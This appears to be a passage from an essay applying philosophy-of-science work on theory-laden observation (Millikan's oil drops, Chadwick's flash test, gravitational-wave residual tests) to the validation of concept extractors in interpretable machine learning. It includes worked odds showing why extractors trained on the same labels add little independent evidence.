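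In the revision, Termine and colleagues drop the term "theory-aid" but still accept that scientists need theory to use these models. They also count a field's vocabulary as part of its theory. They disagree with Andrews largely about where building a model begins. They treat preparing the data as a separate, earlier job, while Andrews includes it among the places where theory enters. On both views, a trained model can inherit assumptions from its data, which is what matters to someone reading an explanation.

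In a CBM, the dependence is more direct than in theory-infection. The training procedure may not depend on ornithology, but the designer chooses "crest" as a concept and trains a unit to match the labels for it.

### Why a check can still fail

In *Observation* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), the philosopher Peter Kosso argues that even if theories shape the observations that test them, they aren't certain to pass, since observations have often counted against theories. He suggests that a test can avoid circularity if the theories behind an observation are independent of the theory under test. For example, a doctor who tests whether a drug lowers fever relies on a theory of how thermometers work. That theory may be wrong, but it includes no claim about the drug, so it gives no reason to expect a result in the drug's favour.

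A test can be useful even without this independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher James Woodward, about Robert Millikan's measurements of the electric charge on oil drops. Millikan assumed that charge comes in equal units, which influenced both his measurements and how he described them, but didn't guarantee the result. If he measured charges of 3.2, 4.8 and 8.0, all multiples of 1.6, the same apparatus could instead have given 3.2, 3.9 and 5.5, which are not all multiples of 1.6.

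Millikan's notebooks also show how an experimenter can undermine such a test. For one drop in April 1912, he wrote "Publish" next to the data. He then calculated a charge that disagreed with his other results, wrote "Won't work", and never published the measurement or his reason for omitting it. A designer who drops test photographs because the extractor misreads them makes the same mistake, unless there is a reason to exclude them that doesn't depend on the extractor's answer.

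Bogen and Woodward (1988) argue in *Saving the Phenomena* that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether observation is theory-laden. They distinguish data, such as individual thermometer readings, from phenomena, such as the melting point of lead. Repeated readings differ slightly because of impurities, the thermometer, how someone reads it and many other small causes. Scientists estimate the melting point from the average, and may report it as 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees. A theory of molecules can explain why lead melts near that temperature, but it can't explain each reading. Scientists have to study the sources of error to decide whether the estimate is reliable, and a general theory of perception would help them little.

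The same distinction applies to an extractor. One crest score is data, while the claim that the extractor detects crests is a conclusion from many scores under different conditions. As with wrong labels, averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, the average of its readings will also be two degrees too high.

*The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* objects that models in scientific AI routinely predict data, which Bogen and Woodward thought theories typically can't do. This may weaken their claim, but it doesn't remove the need to find common errors, because a model could predict a faulty thermometer's readings very accurately by learning the fault.

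In a related argument, Oh (2024) claims in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that approximate explanations of AI systems can contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge the approximations and test the resulting claims empirically. On this view, an explanation can rest on some assumptions, but it needs evidence that its claims hold up.

### How scientists tested theory-laden observations

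The dispute over Pettersson's flashes began when his assistants reported flashes from silicon and several other elements under radioactive bombardment, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none in similar experiments. Chadwick secretly kept particles from the screen at times and showed that the reports of flashes hardly depended on whether particles reached it. Watching the screen himself would only have compared one observer's reports with another's.

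Both sides could accept this test because it assumed only that particles can't cause flashes on a screen they don't reach. It showed that the assistants' counts were no evidence that silicon emits particles, without assuming or proving that silicon emits none.

Robert Wood, the American physicist whose visit exposed the problem with N-rays, used a similar method. Blondlot believed that a prism in the apparatus spread the rays into separate bands. Wood secretly removed the prism in the darkened room, and the reported positions of the bands stayed the same. People could see that the missing prism wasn't producing the bands whether or not they believed N-rays existed.

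Priestley and Lavoisier had no such test to settle their dispute, but they could still share measurements. They put a gas in a marked tube over water, noted the water level, added what Priestley called "nitrous air" (nitric oxide) and noted the level again. They agreed on the levels even though they disagreed about phlogiston. Their agreement doesn't show which theory was right, or that the measurements were correct, since a badly marked tube would have misled both chemists.

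Gravitational-wave research is a harder case, because the theory being tested also helps produce the results. Detectors such as LIGO and Virgo record tiny distortions of space from events like black hole mergers. Researchers use models based on general relativity to work out the masses and other properties of the black holes. As the philosopher Elder explains, they have to assume that these models are valid to interpret the signals, but only the same signals can show that the models are valid.

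The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two tests that researchers use despite this circularity. In the first, they subtract the best-fitting predicted signal ĥ from the data d:

r = d − ĥ.

If the model is adequate, the remainder r should look like ordinary detector noise, and any other pattern would be a warning. This test can reveal that the theory has missed something even if researchers have no name or model for it. In the second test, researchers estimate the merger's properties once from the low-frequency part of the signal and once from the high-frequency part, then check whether the results agree.

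Either test could count against general relativity, even though both rely on it. *A Gaussian process framework for testing general relativity with gravitational waves* (2025) applied another method to recorded events and found no evidence of a deviation. For one event, it limited any deviation to as little as 7% of the signal's strength, with 90% credibility. A smaller deviation could have gone unnoticed. So could one that looked like a change in the black holes' masses, because fitting the model with different masses would leave no unusual remainder.

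The tests can also raise false alarms. Moore, Finch and colleagues (2021) warned in *Testing general relativity with gravitational-wave catalogs* that small errors in the models could add up over many events and look like evidence against general relativity. This is a serious practical problem, but it is also evidence against the sceptic, because a test that guaranteed the theory's success could not produce false evidence against it.

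Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-Laden Are Observations of Black Holes?*, classify the strategies scientists use to reduce such dependence on theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five. They developed the list for physics and astronomy, so the examples in the last column extend their work to concept extractors.

| Strategy | What scientists do | What a designer could do with a crest extractor |
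|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | look for evidence that relies on different assumptions | ask someone to examine the bird itself |
| Weakening | relax an assumption and include the resulting variation in the reported uncertainty | retrain with different decisions on doubtful labels and report the range of scores |
| Explicit alternatives | compare the data with a particular rival theory | test whether the score follows feeders instead of crests |
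| Generic effects | look for signs that many rival theories would predict | check whether the system's errors cluster in one kind of photograph |
| Parameterization | add adjustable terms for possible departures from the theory | add an unnamed unit and measure how much it changes the decisions |

### Which checks on an extractor are independent

Independence in Kosso's sense is relative to a particular error. A check on an extractor is useful if the error it is meant to detect wouldn't also distort the check. The table applies this standard to several checks.

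| Check | What it shares with the extractor | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unused photographs from the same dataset | source of labels, kind of picture, vocabulary | a labelling mistake or misleading cue that runs through the whole dataset |
| A second extractor trained on the same labels | labels, vocabulary and usually the pictures | any mistake that both learned from the labels |
| An oracle head | vocabulary | misreadings that leave the answer right |
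| An expert who labels the photographs without seeing the scores | photographs and vocabulary | features that the photograph hides or the list omits |
| Photographs with the crest edited out | vocabulary | features that the list omits |
| An expert who examines the bird and describes it freely | neither the labels, the pictures nor the concept list | anything the expert overlooks or has no words for |

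The expert who labels the photographs shouldn't see the extractor's scores first. Someone who has just read "crest: 0.9" may label an unclear photograph as showing a crest, much as Pettersson's assistants may have reported the flashes they expected. The expert's labels would then partly repeat the extractor's scores.

Designers can also use Chadwick's method to test the person or model that supplies the labels. Suppose a vision–language model marks a crest in 90 of 100 photographs of crested birds. The designer edits out the crests, mixes the new pictures with others and runs the model again. If it still marks a crest in 88 of the 100, its labels depend mostly on something other than the crest, and the designer can discover this before training an extractor on them. The test assumes that the editing removed the crest completely and left no traces that affect the label. A second set of pictures,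 with a similar edit to another part of the bird, would help to check this.

Only the last check in the table can easily reveal that the concept list lacks something. An expert who has to answer "crest or no crest?" can correct a reading but can't report that the important difference is in the wings. Before showing a few experts the list, the designer could therefore ask them to explain in their own words why they would call one bird a cardinal and another a tanager. If several of them give a reason that isn't on the list, it is a candidate for a new concept. The experts may all miss the same thing because they have their own vocabulary, but the designer's list doesn't limit what they can report.

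### Why two extractors may count as one witness

If two extractors detect a crest, that seems to be stronger evidence than a single detection. How much stronger depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose half the birds have crests, and a labelling model mislabels 10% of the birds with crests and 10% of those without. Its errors follow a pattern that an extractor can learn, such as mistaking a tuft of leaves for a crest. A designer trains two extractors on its labels. Each extractor gives the same answer as the labelling model would on 98% of new photographs, and the two differ from it independently.

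One extractor then reports a crest for

- 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88.4% of birds with crests;
- 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 11.6% of birds without them.

A report of a crest is therefore about 7.6 times as likely if the bird has one. Both extractors report a crest for

- 0.9 × 0.98² + 0.1 × 0.02² = 86.4% of birds with crests;
- 0.1 × 0.98² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 9.6% of birds without them.

Because half the birds have crests, the ratio of these percentages gives the odds that a bird has one.

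| Who reports a crest | Odds that the bird has one |
|---|---|
| One extractor | 7.6 to 1 |
| Two extractors trained on the same model's labels | 9.0 to 1 |
| Any number of extractors trained on those labels, all agreeing | never above 9 to 1 |
| Two equally accurate extractors with independent errors | 58 to 1 |

The second extractor helps a little, because it can reveal where the first departed from the labels. But however many extractors are added, they can only establish which labels the labelling model would have given. That model is wrong about one bird in ten, and adding extractors does not correct its errors.

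This problem can extend across a whole field, because researchers often use the same datasets. Termine and colleagues mention dSprites, a standard image dataset that has appeared in more than 150 publications. CUB has a similar role in CBM research, so bird extractors may agree only because they learned from the same labels.

Using a different model to label the second extractor's pictures may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors, because the two labelling models may have learned from similar images and captions. A designer can measure the overlap in their errors on a few hundred crestless birds that experts have identified. If each model wrongly reports a crest on 10% of the birds and the errors are independent, both should make this error on about 1%. If both make it on 8%, the second model adds very little evidence.
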